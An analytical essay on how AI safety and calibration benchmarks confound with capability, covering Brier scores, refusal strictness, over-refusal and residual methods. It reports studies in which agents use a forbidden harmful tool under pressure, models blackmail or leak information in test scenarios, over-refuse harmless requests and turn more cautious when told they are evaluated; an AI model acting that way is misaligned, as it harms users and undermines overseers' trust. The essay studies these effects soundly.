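For each answer, let c be the model's confidence, and let z be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The *Brier score* is the average of (c − z)², so lower is better. For the *root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error*, we group the answers by confidence and let a be the share of right answers in the group with confidence c. The error is the square root of the average of (c − a)² over all answers.

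To see how the two are related, take the group of answers with confidence c. The right answers, a share a of the group, contribute (1 − c)² each, and the wrong ones contribute c² each. The group's average is therefore

a(1 − c)² + (1 − a)c² = c² − 2ac + a = (c − a)² + a(1 − a).

Averaging over all groups splits the Brier score into a *calibration term*, from (c − a)², and a *refinement term*, from a(1 − a). The RMS calibration error is the square root of the calibration term. If every stated confidence matched the true accuracy of its group, only the refinement term would remain.

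Three invented models show what each term rewards.

| Model | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Calibration term | Refinement term | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 95% on half its answers (90% of them right), 55% on the rest (50% right) | 0.0025 | 0.17 | 0.1725 |
| B | 70% | Always 70% | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| C | 90% | Always 100% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

Model C has the best Brier score because it is more accurate than the other two models, even though it is the worst calibrated, with an RMS calibration error of 10 points.

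Model B is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to check, while Model A's is slightly off but far more informative. The refinement term reflects both this difference and accuracy. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), which scores models' forecasts on prediction markets, splits refinement into *uncertainty* minus *resolution*. Uncertainty depends only on the overall rate of right answers, and resolution measures how well the confidences separate right answers from wrong ones. Both models have an uncertainty of 0.21, but A has a resolution of 0.04 and B has a resolution of zero.

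Calibration error does not measure how often a model is right, which users care about. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives an extreme example in which a model is always wrong and always states 0% confidence, so its calibration error is zero.

### Adjustment by design and by regression

Ren and colleagues measured how closely each score follows accuracy across models. Language models answered MMLU's exam questions, and image classifiers labelled ImageNet photographs.

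| Score | Correlation with accuracy, chat models | Correlation with accuracy, image classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 95.5% | 98.5% |
| RMS calibration error | 20.1% | 15.2% |

The results barely changed on two other language tests. For base models the contrast was even larger, 98.6% for the Brier score against 2.5% for calibration error. With 26 chat models, a correlation of 20.1% is compatible with a true value from about −20% to +55%, so it doesn't establish that calibration error is unrelated to accuracy. The gap between the two scores is still very large. Ren and colleagues conclude that the Brier score is suitable for comparing calibration methods on a single model, where accuracy stays fixed, but highly misleading for comparing different models.

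One could instead keep the Brier score, fit a trend line on accuracy and use the residuals. Unlike those residuals, calibration error needs no reference models, so adding a new model to the comparison doesn't change the other models' scores. A calibration error of zero also means that a model's confidence matches its accuracy, which a residual of zero doesn't show. Suppose every reference model's confidence is always ten points above its accuracy. Their Brier scores all lie on the curve 0.01 + a(1 − a), where a is accuracy, and a new model with the same fault gets a residual of zero even though its calibration error is ten points.

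A built-in control is also harder to leave out than a separate adjustment. Ren and colleagues use BBQ, a test of social bias, to illustrate how developers ignore a benchmark's intended use. Some BBQ questions give the model enough context to answer correctly, and the benchmark includes them only as a comparison for the ambiguous questions. Scores on the questions with enough context have a capabilities correlation of 76.8%, but Google DeepMind reported them as a safety metric.

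*ConfidenceBench* (2026) still uses the Brier score to rank the calibration of 15 models. The most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, does not rank first, and a human tester with only 70.5% accuracy is in the top three. So a ranking by Brier score can differ from a ranking by accuracy, but the score alone doesn't show whether a model did well because of its accuracy, calibration or resolution.

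A *skill score* is a compromise that keeps resolution. *Identifiability of Neologism Dynamics from Aggregate Corpus Counts* (2026), a study of how new words spread, uses one to judge its forecasts. The score is 1 minus the ratio of the forecast's Brier score to the Brier score of a constant forecast at the true rate. For a language model with accuracy a, the constant forecast has a Brier score of a(1 − a). Model A gets +0.18, B 0 and C −0.11, which seems to rank the quality of their confidence correctly. The skill score needs no trend line either, but it becomes unstable near 100% accuracy, where a(1 − a) is almost zero.

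### How accuracy gets back in

Calibration error depends on accuracy even without the refinement term. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) considers a model that gives every answer the same confidence q. Its calibration error is |a − q|, where a is its accuracy. If two models always give 90% confidence, and one is right 50% of the time and the other 80%, their calibration errors are 40 and 10 percentage points. For overconfident models, each extra point of accuracy reduces calibration error by a point, even if their stated confidence stays the same.

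They proved a more general version for *expected calibration error* (ECE), which averages the absolute gaps between confidence and accuracy instead of squaring them. Suppose two models have the same distribution of confidence when they are right, and the same when they are wrong, and both are overconfident at every level. If their average confidence is μ₁ when right and μ₀ when wrong, their errors differ by

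(difference in accuracy) × (1 − μ₁ + μ₀).

With averages of 95% and 85%, a 30-point lead in accuracy lowers the error by 27 points.

Yang and colleagues compared pairs of open models on five tests. Some pairs differed in size, others in how much the model reasoned before answering. The difference in expected calibration error (ECE) had a correlation of −0.67 with the difference in accuracy. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of only 20.1%, but both results can hold. If some models are overconfident and others underconfident, higher accuracy reduces calibration error in the overconfident models and increases it in the underconfident ones, so the overall correlation can be weak. It should be strong where nearly all models are overconfident.

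Yang and colleagues propose three methods for comparing models' calibration at matched accuracy. The first uses only questions that both models got right or both got wrong. The second reweights one model's answers until its accuracy equals the other's. The third has both models judge the same pool of answers. The model with the lower raw calibration error also had the lower error under all three methods in only 28.3% of 120 comparisons.

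Matching can penalise good calibration, so that figure doesn't mean that the raw rankings were usually wrong. Suppose model B always reports 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time, while a rival always reports 60% and is right 50% of the time. Their raw calibration errors are 0 and 10 points. Reweighting B's answers so that only half are right raises its error to 20 points and reverses the ranking, although B's reported confidence matched its actual accuracy. The method assumes that a model would keep the same confidence in its right and wrong answers if its accuracy changed, but a calibrated model would adjust. The formula above is a good reason to be wary of raw comparisons, but the reweighted error doesn't show whether a user should believe a model that reports 70% confidence.

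### Humanity's Last Exam

The effect of accuracy should be especially strong on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions on many subjects. Models state a confidence from 0% to 100% with each answer, and *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) reports their RMS calibration error alongside accuracy. All the models it tested were badly overconfident.

In August 2025, Scale AI's leaderboard for *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a test the company helped create, listed 33 results. Across these results, the rank correlation between accuracy and calibration error is about −0.74. A developer can therefore expect calibration error on this test to fall simply because its models know more. But calibration error still varies widely among results with similar accuracy. Five of the results have accuracies between 18% and 22%, and their calibration errors are 34, 39, 57, 71 and 72 points.

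The encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* reproduces newer Scale AI figures from February 2026. The last column below is the error a model of the same accuracy would have if its stated confidence were always 100%.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if always certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9% | 50 | 54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4% | 46 | 66 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49 | 68 |
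| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67 | 76 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5 Pro have nearly equal calibration errors, but Gemini does little better than an always-certain model of the same accuracy would, while GPT-5 Pro does much better. Accuracy has since risen further, with Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam* page listing Claude Fable 5 at 55.5% in August 2026. At that accuracy, a model that always reported complete certainty would have a calibration error of about 45 points, lower than any in the table, so its developer could advertise the best calibration of the group even though the model never reported any uncertainty.

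Scale AI and its partners kept a question only if several leading models got it wrong, which adds to the measured overconfidence. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model assigns 90% confidence to its answers on a thousand candidate questions and gets 900 right. If the filter used that model, only the other 100 questions could pass, and on those it would be 90% confident and always wrong. Later models are less affected to the extent that they make different mistakes.

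Some of the answers in the key were also wrong. *HLE-Verified* (2026) corrected questions and answers and retested models. Gemini 3 Pro itself did not change between the tests, but on the revised questions its accuracy rose from 19.0% to 48.9% and its calibration error fell from 74 to 45 points. The 29-point drop in error nearly matches the 30-point rise in accuracy, consistent with the one-for-one relationship that Yang and colleagues derive for an overconfident model.

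More recent models are still overconfident on other tasks. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models from six companies, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on questions whose evidence was hard to find. Answers given with 90% to 100% confidence were right far less often than that. The models also stated more than 80% confidence in 120 of their 167 wrong answers, but this figure alone doesn't prove miscalibration, since a calibrated model is also wrong on a tenth of the answers to which it gives 90%.

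### Difficulty and post-training

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) varies difficulty while keeping the task the same. Its test, LifeEval, gives a model a person's sex and an age the person has reached. The model guesses the person's age at death and states how likely the guess is to be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables supply the actual probability.

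For the one-year range, the 11 models had an average confidence of 34.2%, but the actual probability was 9.6%. For the 20-year range, they were underconfident, with an average confidence of 80.5% and an actual probability of 92.0%. People show the same *hard-easy effect*, in which confidence changes less with difficulty than accuracy does. A model's calibration error therefore depends on the mix of questions. Adding easy questions can lower an overconfident model's error or make the model underconfident.

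LifeEval also keeps accuracy nearly equal across models, because even a perfect guesser would average only 56.8%. Claude Haiku 3 averaged 53.0% with an ECE of 26.7 points, and Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 53.8% with an ECE of 2.5 points. The average ECE was 3.7 points for the five reasoning models and 15.0 for the six chat models. These differences can't come from accuracy on the test, but they may still come from general capability, because the reasoning models were mostly newer and stronger, and estimating a probability from life expectancy is a skill. The algebra controls only for accuracy on the test, not for the capability score.

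Post-training can improve or worsen calibration. Ren and colleagues found that RMS calibration error was 11.5% higher on average in chat models than in base models. One possible reason, which Michael and colleagues mention, is that training on people's ratings may teach a model to sound surer than it should if people prefer confident answers. The low errors of the reasoning models suggest that other kinds of post-training may help, but the study didn't compare the same model before and after training.

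Calibration error compares each model's confidence with its own accuracy, so it can reveal harm common to all chat models. A trend line fitted only to chat models would hide that harm.

### One answer or the whole question

Measured calibration error depends on how researchers group the answers. Few answers share exactly the same confidence, so researchers sort them into bins and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. This can hide errors. Suppose half the answers in a bin are given at 95% confidence and are right 85% of the time, while the other half are given at 85% confidence and are right 95% of the time. Average confidence and accuracy are both 90%, so the measured error is zero. Small bins can show error where there is none. *TCSAlgBench* (2026), which tests proofs in theoretical computer science, uses a bin setting of 40 for its 398 problems. With 40 answers per bin,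 a perfectly calibrated model that is right half the time would show an error of about 8 points by chance.

*On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) avoids bins by scoring a model's confidence in solving a question rather than its confidence that one answer is right. These differ because language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same model may solve a question on one attempt and fail on the next. Confidence in solving the question should match μ, the share of attempts that would succeed. The paper estimates μ from 100 attempts per question and scores a stated confidence s by the average of (s − μ)².

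The two kinds of score differ by the randomness of the attempts:

average of (s − μ)² = expected Brier score for one answer − average of μ(1 − μ).

Suppose a model solves a question on 60% of attempts. A stated confidence of 60% then has an expected Brier score of 0.24, all of it due to chance, and the squared difference between the confidence and the solve rate is 0. For a stated confidence of 100%, the expected Brier score is 0.40 and the squared difference is 0.16.

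This measure also penalizes a model that outputs only its average accuracy as its confidence. Suppose model B solves half the questions on 90% of attempts and the other half on 50%. If it outputs 70% for every question, its calibration error is zero, but its confidence is 20 points off on each question and it scores 0.04 on this measure.

Calibration scores still depend on difficulty, however. When Qwen3-8B stated its confidence before answering, it scored 0.046 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 0.474 on the much harder factual questions of SimpleQA Verified, where random confidences would have scored a better 0.311. The low score on GSM8K is weak evidence of self-knowledge, because a model that solves nearly every problem can score well by always stating near-certainty.

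## Refusal and harmful compliance

Everyone can agree that lower calibration error is better, but there is no such agreement on whether models should refuse more or less often. A test of harmful requests measures how many a model refuses, so a model that refuses everything, even harmless requests, scores 100%. A test of *over-refusal* uses harmless requests that resemble harmful ones and measures how many a model answers, so a model can score 100% by answering everything. Both models can do this without understanding the requests.

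### How little capability predicts

Ren and colleagues score jailbreak resistance as the share of attacks that fail. They report capabilities correlations between −28% and −43%, so more capable models were somewhat easier to jailbreak. The weaker of these correlations could easily be due to chance if it comes from the usual 26 chat models. As with sycophancy, part of the trend may also come from weak models that can't follow a complicated prompt, since an attack counts as failed when the model doesn't understand it.

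Adjusting for capability changes little here. If a safety score correlates at r with capability, the residuals from a straight-line fit to capability correlate at √(1 − r²) with the raw scores. The table applies this formula to several tests, treating rank correlations as ordinary ones.

| Safety score | Correlation with capability | Correlation of residual with raw score |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.81 | 0.59 |
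| Jailbreak resistance, strongest correlation | −0.43 | 0.90 |
| Jailbreak resistance, weakest correlation | −0.28 | 0.96 |
| PropensityBench | 0.10 | 0.99 |

For TruthfulQA, the residual ranks models quite differently from the raw score. For the other tests, the two rankings are much the same.

*PropensityBench* was designed to keep ability out of the score. An agent gets a task and two tools, either of which is supposed to complete it. The instructions forbid one tool because it would cause harm. The permitted tool always returns an error, and increasingly urgent messages press the agent to finish. The score is the share of scenarios in which the agent uses the forbidden tool. It ranges from 10.5% for OpenAI's o3 to 79.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the small Qwen 3 8B scores nearly as high, at 75.2%.

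The correlation of 0.10 comes from only 12 models, so the true value could be anywhere from about −0.5 to +0.6. The design also doesn't fully rule out the effect of ability. An agent has to look up several pieces of information before it can use the permitted tool, while the forbidden one needs no inputs, so a weak model might use the forbidden tool partly because it is easier to operate.

Test conditions can change a safety score much more than a capability adjustment does. Gemini 2.0 Flash used a forbidden tool in 3.7% of scenarios without pressure and 77.8% under pressure. OpenAI's o4-mini's rate rose from 15.8% to 59.3% when the tool had a harmless-sounding name, although the instructions still explained the consequences of using it. Adjusting for capability would leave nearly all of these differences in the residual.

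### Strict models and lenient models

How a model treats harmful requests is a much better guide to how it treats harmless ones. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*. They collected answers from up to 192 chat models on eight safety tests with about 5,000 questions, then estimated each model's ability on each test with the same kind of formula as the Epoch Capabilities Index. On a test of harmful requests, "ability" means a tendency to refuse, and a difficult question is one that few models refuse.

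Among the 134 models with a valid score on every question, abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, two tests of harmful requests, have a correlation of 0.89. Both correlate negatively, between −0.67 and −0.77, with ability on OR-Bench-Hard, which contains 1,318 harmless requests that look harmful and rewards answering them. Models that refuse more harmful requests thus usually refuse more harmless ones too. A straight line fitted to abilities on either test of harmful requests would explain between 45% and 59% of the variation on OR-Bench-Hard. The corresponding figures for capability and jailbreak resistance are 8% to 18%.

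Fonseca Rivera and colleagues then used *factor analysis*, which looks for a few underlying quantities that could produce the observed correlations. One factor explains 47% of the variance between models, two explain 69% and three explain 77%. They named the three factors after the tests most closely connected with each:

- *Refusal strictness* has HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and a third test of harmful requests, AHB, at one end and OR-Bench-Hard at the other.
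- *Truthfulness* combines TruthfulQA with Do-Not-Answer.
- *Contextual harm* combines AdvBench with Health-ORSC, a test of borderline health questions.

These names are only summaries. Do-Not-Answer, for example, tests how models respond to harmful requests, so its place under truthfulness is odd. Of the eight tests, only AdvBench and Health-ORSC are scored by string matching, which checks answers for particular wording, so the third factor may partly reflect the scoring method. Some of the statistical criteria also favour two factors over three. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues consider it well established only that there are at least two factors.

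The refusal strictness and truthfulness factors are nearly uncorrelated (0.01). If both closely followed general capability, they would be strongly correlated, positively or negatively. TruthfulQA scores did follow capability in 2024, so this is indirect evidence that strictness doesn't. Individual tests can still be correlated. TruthfulQA and AHB have a correlation of −0.56, so a high score on one safety test can predict a low score on another.

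This makes an average of safety scores hard to interpret. The average pairwise correlation among HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard is −0.18. It rises to +0.78 when OR-Bench-Hard is reversed so that refusing harmless requests raises the score. A 25-question test, with questions chosen to suit each model, then reproduces the models' ranking on the combined score much better, with a rank correlation of 0.96 instead of 0.79. The reversed average rewards over-refusal, so it measures strictness and should not be presented as a safety score, even though it is clearly better statistically.

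Training can also make a single model stricter. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites an earlier experiment by Rong and colleagues on a model that answers questions about pictures. The model refused 21.0% of harmless requests before safety training and 64.0% or 95.0% afterwards, depending on the training method. The 2026 paper describes the increase from its own training as modest by comparison, although refusal of harmful requests in one of its tests rose from 9.7% to 96.5%. Safety training therefore often causes over-refusal, but the amount varies widely.

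An instruction can raise a model's score on harmful requests without any training. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible, the models' HarmBench ability rose by a median of 1.69 units on the logit scale. For a request with an average slope of 1, that would raise the chance of a refusal from 50% to 84%. The experiment used only harmful requests, so it doesn't show how many more harmless requests the models would have refused under the same instruction.

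### The residual as a measure of discrimination

A simple model shows why refusals of harmful and harmless requests go together, and what a residual from their trend line would mean. Suppose a language model gives every request a level of suspicion and refuses those above a threshold t. For harmless requests, the levels follow a bell curve with mean 0, and for harmful ones a bell curve with mean d. Both curves have a standard deviation of 1. The model then refuses a share Φ(d − t) of the harmful requests and answers a share Φ(t) of the harmless ones. On the probit scale, these shares are d − t and t, so

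probit(harmful requests refused) + probit(harmless requests answered) = d.

The threshold, which determines how strict the model is, cancels out of the sum. The remaining term, d, measures *discrimination*, how well the model tells harmful requests from harmless ones. With d = 2, a model with a threshold of 0 refuses 97.7% of harmful requests and answers 50% of harmless ones. A threshold of 1 gives 84.1% for both, and a threshold of 2 gives 50% and 97.7%. Models with equal discrimination but different thresholds lie on a falling line with a slope of −1. Models with equal thresholds but different discrimination would refuse different shares of harmful requests and answer the same share of harmless ones. The strong negative correlations suggest that today's models differ mainly in strictness.

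The example below compares invented models with a trend line at d = 2. Each model's residual is the share of harmless requests it answers minus the share the line predicts from the model's refusal rate on harmful requests.

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered | Line predicts | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 95% | 75% | 64% | +11 |
| Q | 99% | 30% | 37% | −7 |
| R | 80% | 90% | 88% | +2 |
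| S, refuses 99% of all requests at random | 99% | 1% | 37% | −36 |

Q and S tie for first on harmful requests alone. Ranked by the residual, P is first and S is far below the others, with a discrimination of exactly zero. A plain average of the two percentages would also show that S does poorly, but it would put P and R level at 85%, whereas P ranks above R by the residual.

R still complies with a fifth of the harmful requests, so its small positive residual doesn't make it safe. Whoever deploys a model has to decide how many refusals of harmless questions to accept for each refusal of a harmful one, and the answer is different for a cooking assistant and a chemistry assistant. The residual only shows whether a model achieves a better trade-off between the two kinds of refusal than other models do. Calculating d directly needs no reference models, but it assumes that the two bell curves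 are equally wide. A fitted line can have a different slope if that fits the data better.

Discrimination is also harder to measure than strictness. If two standardised scores have a correlation of −0.7, about 85% of their combined variance lies along the trend line and 15% across it. Random errors in the scores affect both directions equally, so they make up a much larger share of the residual than of the strictness score.

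Telling a harmful request from a harmless lookalike takes understanding, so discrimination may well rise with general capability even if strictness doesn't. The eight tests of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues can't show whether it does, because none of them measures general capability. Adding a capability score as a second predictor, much as Shi and colleagues did with two in-distribution accuracies, would separate better judgement about harm from better general understanding. I would leave the capability score out when choosing a model, because users benefit from better discrimination whatever its source.

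### Incompetence and the judge

Tests such as AgentHarm count failed attempts at a harmful task as safe, so a model can look safe because it is incompetent. Incompetence can also make a model look dangerous, depending on how the judge scores useless answers.

In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small chat models from the Llama and Qwen families on harmless tasks. They then gave the models 1,840 harmful requests and had another language model, Llama Guard, judge the answers. Some of the training tasks required only a letter or the word "true" or "false", and models trained on these tasks sometimes answered harmful requests with a single letter. Llama Guard judged many of these meaningless answers unsafe.

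Fine-tuning Qwen 4B on ARC's multiple-choice science questions raised its accuracy on that task from 78.2% to 86.9%, while the share of its answers that Llama Guard classified as harmful rose from 27.0% to 48.7%. But the model had also partly lost the ability to write coherent answers, and an answer that is only a letter can't help anyone do harm. The two figures therefore don't show that the model became more capable and less safe. Accuracy on the training task can't reveal the loss of coherence, because the task only requires letters. Vishnubhotla and colleagues therefore recommend always reporting *perplexity*, a measure of how improbable a text is according to another language model, which tends to be high for incoherent text.

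A different judge could have scored the same answers as safe. SORRY-Bench's own judge is instructed to record whether an answer complies with the request. A lone letter does not comply, so it should count as safe.

The two judges also differ on coherent answers. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that, for models trained to follow general instructions, compliance rates were generally higher than rates of harmful answers, because a model can respond to a harmful request with safe information instead of refusing. For the smallest model, the two rates often moved in opposite directions during training. A trend line fitted to one rate would be of little use for the other.

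### Comparing safety at a stated capability goal

Vishnubhotla and colleagues criticize research on fine-tuning and safety more generally. Fine-tuning a model requires choosing which layers to change, how many new weights to add and how long to train, and each choice can affect safety. Two well-known methods for preserving safety, SaLoRA and SafeLoRA, were tested with different choices, different harmful requests and different judges, so their published results can't be compared. Vishnubhotla and colleagues propose stating a capability goal, such as accuracy on the task the model is being trained for, and using it to choose the settings before comparing safety.

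Their results for Llama 8B show how much this matters. SafeLoRA changes a fine-tuned model's weights to preserve the effects of its original safety training. The "safest" version has the fewest answers judged harmful, and the "most accurate" version has the highest task accuracy.

| Training task | Method | Accuracy on the task | Answers judged harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | None | 45.9% | 5.1% |
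| GSM8K | Ordinary fine-tuning | 68.5% | 6.9% |
| GSM8K | SafeLoRA, safest | 49.7% | 2.5% |
| GSM8K | SafeLoRA, most accurate | 67.8% | 3.2% |
| Science10k | Ordinary fine-tuning | 74.1% | 3.6% |
| Science10k | SafeLoRA, most accurate | 69.9% | 6.7% |

On GSM8K, the safest version of SafeLoRA loses most of what the model learned, so its low rate of harmful answers is little evidence of whether the method is useful. The most accurate version is a better test, and it cuts harmful answers by more than half while losing less than a point of accuracy. On the science questions, the version chosen for accuracy is less accurate than ordinary fine-tuning and gives more harmful answers.

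This approach serves the same purpose as a capability-adjusted score but needs no trend line across models. It compares versions of one model at similar accuracy, which removes differences in family and pretraining. Only people who can train the model can use it, and the evidence so far covers four small models and English-language tests.

The comparison is also limited because all 1,840 requests are harmful. XSTest, one of the sources, pairs 200 harmful requests with 250 harmless ones that resemble them, but Vishnubhotla and colleagues used only the harmful ones. A drop in harmful answers could therefore come from a model refusing more requests in general. Task accuracy would fall if the model refused mathematics questions, but not if it refused harmless questions about knives.

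### Residuals for single requests

So far each residual has described a model. It is also possible to calculate one for a single request, to find the ones that models handle unexpectedly badly. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, do this for 315 harmful requests in ten languages. They tested 61 configurations of commercial models, many of which are the same model with different sampling settings, and collected ten answers per request. Their formula is

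P(safe answer) = expit(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)]).

Here θ is the model's overall safety and δ its adjustment for the language. On the other side, β is the request's difficulty in English and γ the general difficulty of the language. The slope α determines how sharply the request separates safe models from unsafe ones. What remains is τ, the extra difficulty of one request in one language. (It has nothing to do with relative robustness, which has the same symbol.)

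Suppose θ = 1, β = −2 and α = 1, with no adjustment δ. The model should answer safely 95% of the time in English. If γ is 0.5 for Swahili, the predicted rate for Swahili is 92%. If such models give safe answers to the Swahili version only 73% of the time, τ is 1.5. τ is a residual on the logit scale, but it controls for overall safety rather than general capability.

Zhang and colleagues find the largest shares of unexpectedly difficult requests in Javanese (44%) and Swahili (34%), compared with 17% to 27% in the other seven non-English languages. The residuals are fairly repeatable, with a correlation of 0.90 between two halves of the data, and translation quality explains only about 1% of their variance. But six of the 50 most extreme cases were severe mistranslations, including one that turned a request about stealing a car into one about warming it up. A residual can therefore help find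 errors in a test even when it is of little use for assessing the models.

Overall, the models did not become steadily less safe in languages with less training text. English had the highest failure rate for 22 of the 61 configurations, including all 16 from Grok. Grok's configurations gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of requests in English but only 12.3% in Bengali. Incomprehension can keep a model from complying with a harmful request, but it was too rare to account for this difference. Zhang and colleagues found signs of it in only 2.2% of Grok's safe answers.

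Other models do show the expected decline. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) reports that the average refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 87.9% in languages with plenty of training text to 43.9% in those with little. The models' internal activity still differed between harmful and harmless requests in most of the languages, so a lack of understanding probably isn't the main reason for their decline either.

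Zhang and colleagues conclude that safety is mainly one-dimensional, because a configuration that refuses one kind of harm usually refuses the others. This doesn't contradict the three factors of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, since a test made up of harmful requests can't distinguish strictness from discrimination and combines both into a single safety score. The test also includes some harmless requests. Another language model rated 45 of the 315 as harmless or mostly harmless, and one of these asks how to stop criminals from using one's credit card details, yet a model that refuses to answer it gets credit for safety.

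These residuals also depend on the choice of baseline. When Zhang and colleagues replaced English with other reference languages, any two lists of the 100 requests with the largest residuals shared about 55 requests on average. This overlap is far more than chance would produce, but almost half of each list still depends on the reference language.

Large language-specific residuals also appear outside safety. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) applies a similar analysis to general capability tests. On average across the languages tested, 48.3% of the questions in MGSM, a multilingual set of school mathematics problems, and 31.8% of those in MMLU differed significantly in difficulty from English. Attributing a gap to safety training would first require testing whether the models have similar trouble with harmless questions on the same subjects in the same languages.

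## Whether the residuals measure anything stable

A capability-adjusted score treats the capability score as exact, although it is an estimate from a limited set of test questions. Social scientists have the same problem when they control for something they measured with a questionnaire. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate it with ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths, which rise and fall together over a summer because hot weather increases both. Suppose a researcher has no temperature records and instead controls for how hot people said they felt.

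In Westfall and Yarkoni's simulation of 120 days, ice cream sales and pool deaths had a correlation of 0.49. Controlling for the actual temperature reduced it to −0.02, but controlling for people's ratings of the temperature reduced it only to 0.33. The ratings had a *reliability* of 0.4, which means that 40% of their variance came from real differences in temperature and the rest from error. When Westfall and Yarkoni repeated the simulation 10,000 times, controlling for the ratings each time, ice cream sales still appeared to predict pool deaths in 92% of the runs.

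### Noise in the capability score

To see how random error in the capability score affects a residual, suppose each model's safety score equals its true capability, measured in standard deviations from the average model. The true slope is then 1, and no model has extra safety. The capability score has a reliability of 0.8, so it is the sum of true capability, with a variance of 1, and random error, with a variance of 0.25.

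A line fitted to these scores has a slope of only 0.8, because part of the horizontal spread is error unrelated to safety. Take a model whose true capability is 2, meaning two standard deviations above average. Its capability score is also 2 on average, so the line predicts a safety score of 1.6. Its actual safety score is 2, so its expected residual is +0.4, even though the model is exactly as safe as its capability implies. A model with a true capability of −2 has an expected residual of −0.4.

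This bias affects models chosen for their true capability. Models that *score* 2 on the capability test have an average true capability of 1.6, because some scored that high by luck, and their residuals average zero. But people mostly want the residual of a developer's newest flagship, which they have good reason to think is truly capable. Such a model tends to look safer than it should if safety rises with capability, and less safe than it should if safety falls.

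Correcting the slope to 1 doesn't solve the problem. Models with a true capability of 2 then have an expected residual of zero, but models that score 2 on the capability test have an average residual of −0.4. No straight line through noisy capability scores gives both groups an average residual of zero.

Noise in the capability score can also make two safety tests seem related after adjusting for capability. Suppose each test has a correlation of 0.8 with true capability and they have nothing else in common. Adjusting both for a capability score with a reliability of 0.8 leaves a partial correlation of +0.26 between them. This correlation would usually not be statistically significant in a study of 20 models, but it nearly always would be in a study of 200. Westfall and Yarkoni find that larger samples generally make this kind of false conclusion more likely. In their examples with a reliability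 of 0.8, the rate of false findings is 9% for 300 observations and 25% for 30,000, when it should be 5%.

The selection of questions adds little noise to real capability scores. When Wang and colleagues split their MMLU and GPQA questions into random halves and compared the models' scores on each half, the estimated reliabilities were 0.96 and 0.97. The wording of the questions adds some noise. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026), the median model's result on the standard wording differs from its result on most rewordings for 11.3% of MMLU questions and 15.3% of TruthfulQA questions. These differences go in both directions, so many of them cancel out in a model's total score.

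The more serious error is that a precise score may measure the wrong thing. A researcher who controls for answers to a survey question about income usually wants to control for income itself, and any difference between the two acts as noise. Similarly, MMLU and GPQA measure knowledge very consistently, but their reliability as measures of *general* capability could be far below 0.96, and nobody knows by how much.

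Even a little noise matters if safety follows capability closely. If r is the correlation between the safety and capability scores, the share of the residual's variance that comes from noise is

(noise share of the safety score + r² × noise share of the capability score) / (1 − r²).

The table assumes that noise makes up 10% of the variance of each score.

| Correlation between safety and capability | Noise in the residual |
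|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% |
| 0.4 | 14% |
| 0.8 | 46% |
| 0.9 | 95% |

The residuals are noisiest on the tests that most need adjusting for capability. TruthfulQA, for example, would be in the third row, so nearly half of the variation in its residuals could be due to chance.

Westfall and Yarkoni recommend *structural equation models*, which include measurement error in the model when estimating how the underlying quantities are related. If there is only one score and its reliability is unknown, they suggest repeating the analysis for a range of assumed reliabilities and checking whether the conclusion changes. This would work well for a claim that two safety tests are related even after adjusting for capability.

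Regression calibration, which corrects for error in capability scores, can improve a single model's residual only when some models' scores are less precise than others'. If every score were equally noisy and moved towards the same average, the correction would only rescale the capability axis, and each model would keep its residual. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which tracks the quality-adjusted price of AI services, finds that the error in its capability estimates is far from uniform. It uses regression calibration as one remedy, moving the least precise estimates furthest towards the typical capability of models that entered the market at about the same time.

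### Models beyond the end of the line

A new flagship is often more capable than all the reference models, so predicting its score means extending the line beyond them. The usual formula for prediction error assumes that the line continues in the same direction, so it may understate the error for such a model. With 20 reference models, the formula gives an error only about a third larger for a model four standard deviations above the average than for an average one.

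Wang and colleagues gave 21 models from 2024 and 2025 fictional scenarios in which the model could blackmail someone or leak information. More capable models behaved worse, with a correlation of −0.44 between capability and safety. Among 19 models that they added in 2026, the correlation was +0.07, so the trend may not have continued. Anyone who extended the older trend to the 2026 models would have expected the most capable ones to behave badly and would have given them positive residuals merely for not doing so.

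The correlation for all 40 models together is −0.16. The change from the original figure could still be due to chance, because the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.25 to +0.78. A different mix of developers doesn't seem to explain the change, since subsets with the original mix had a median correlation of −0.17.

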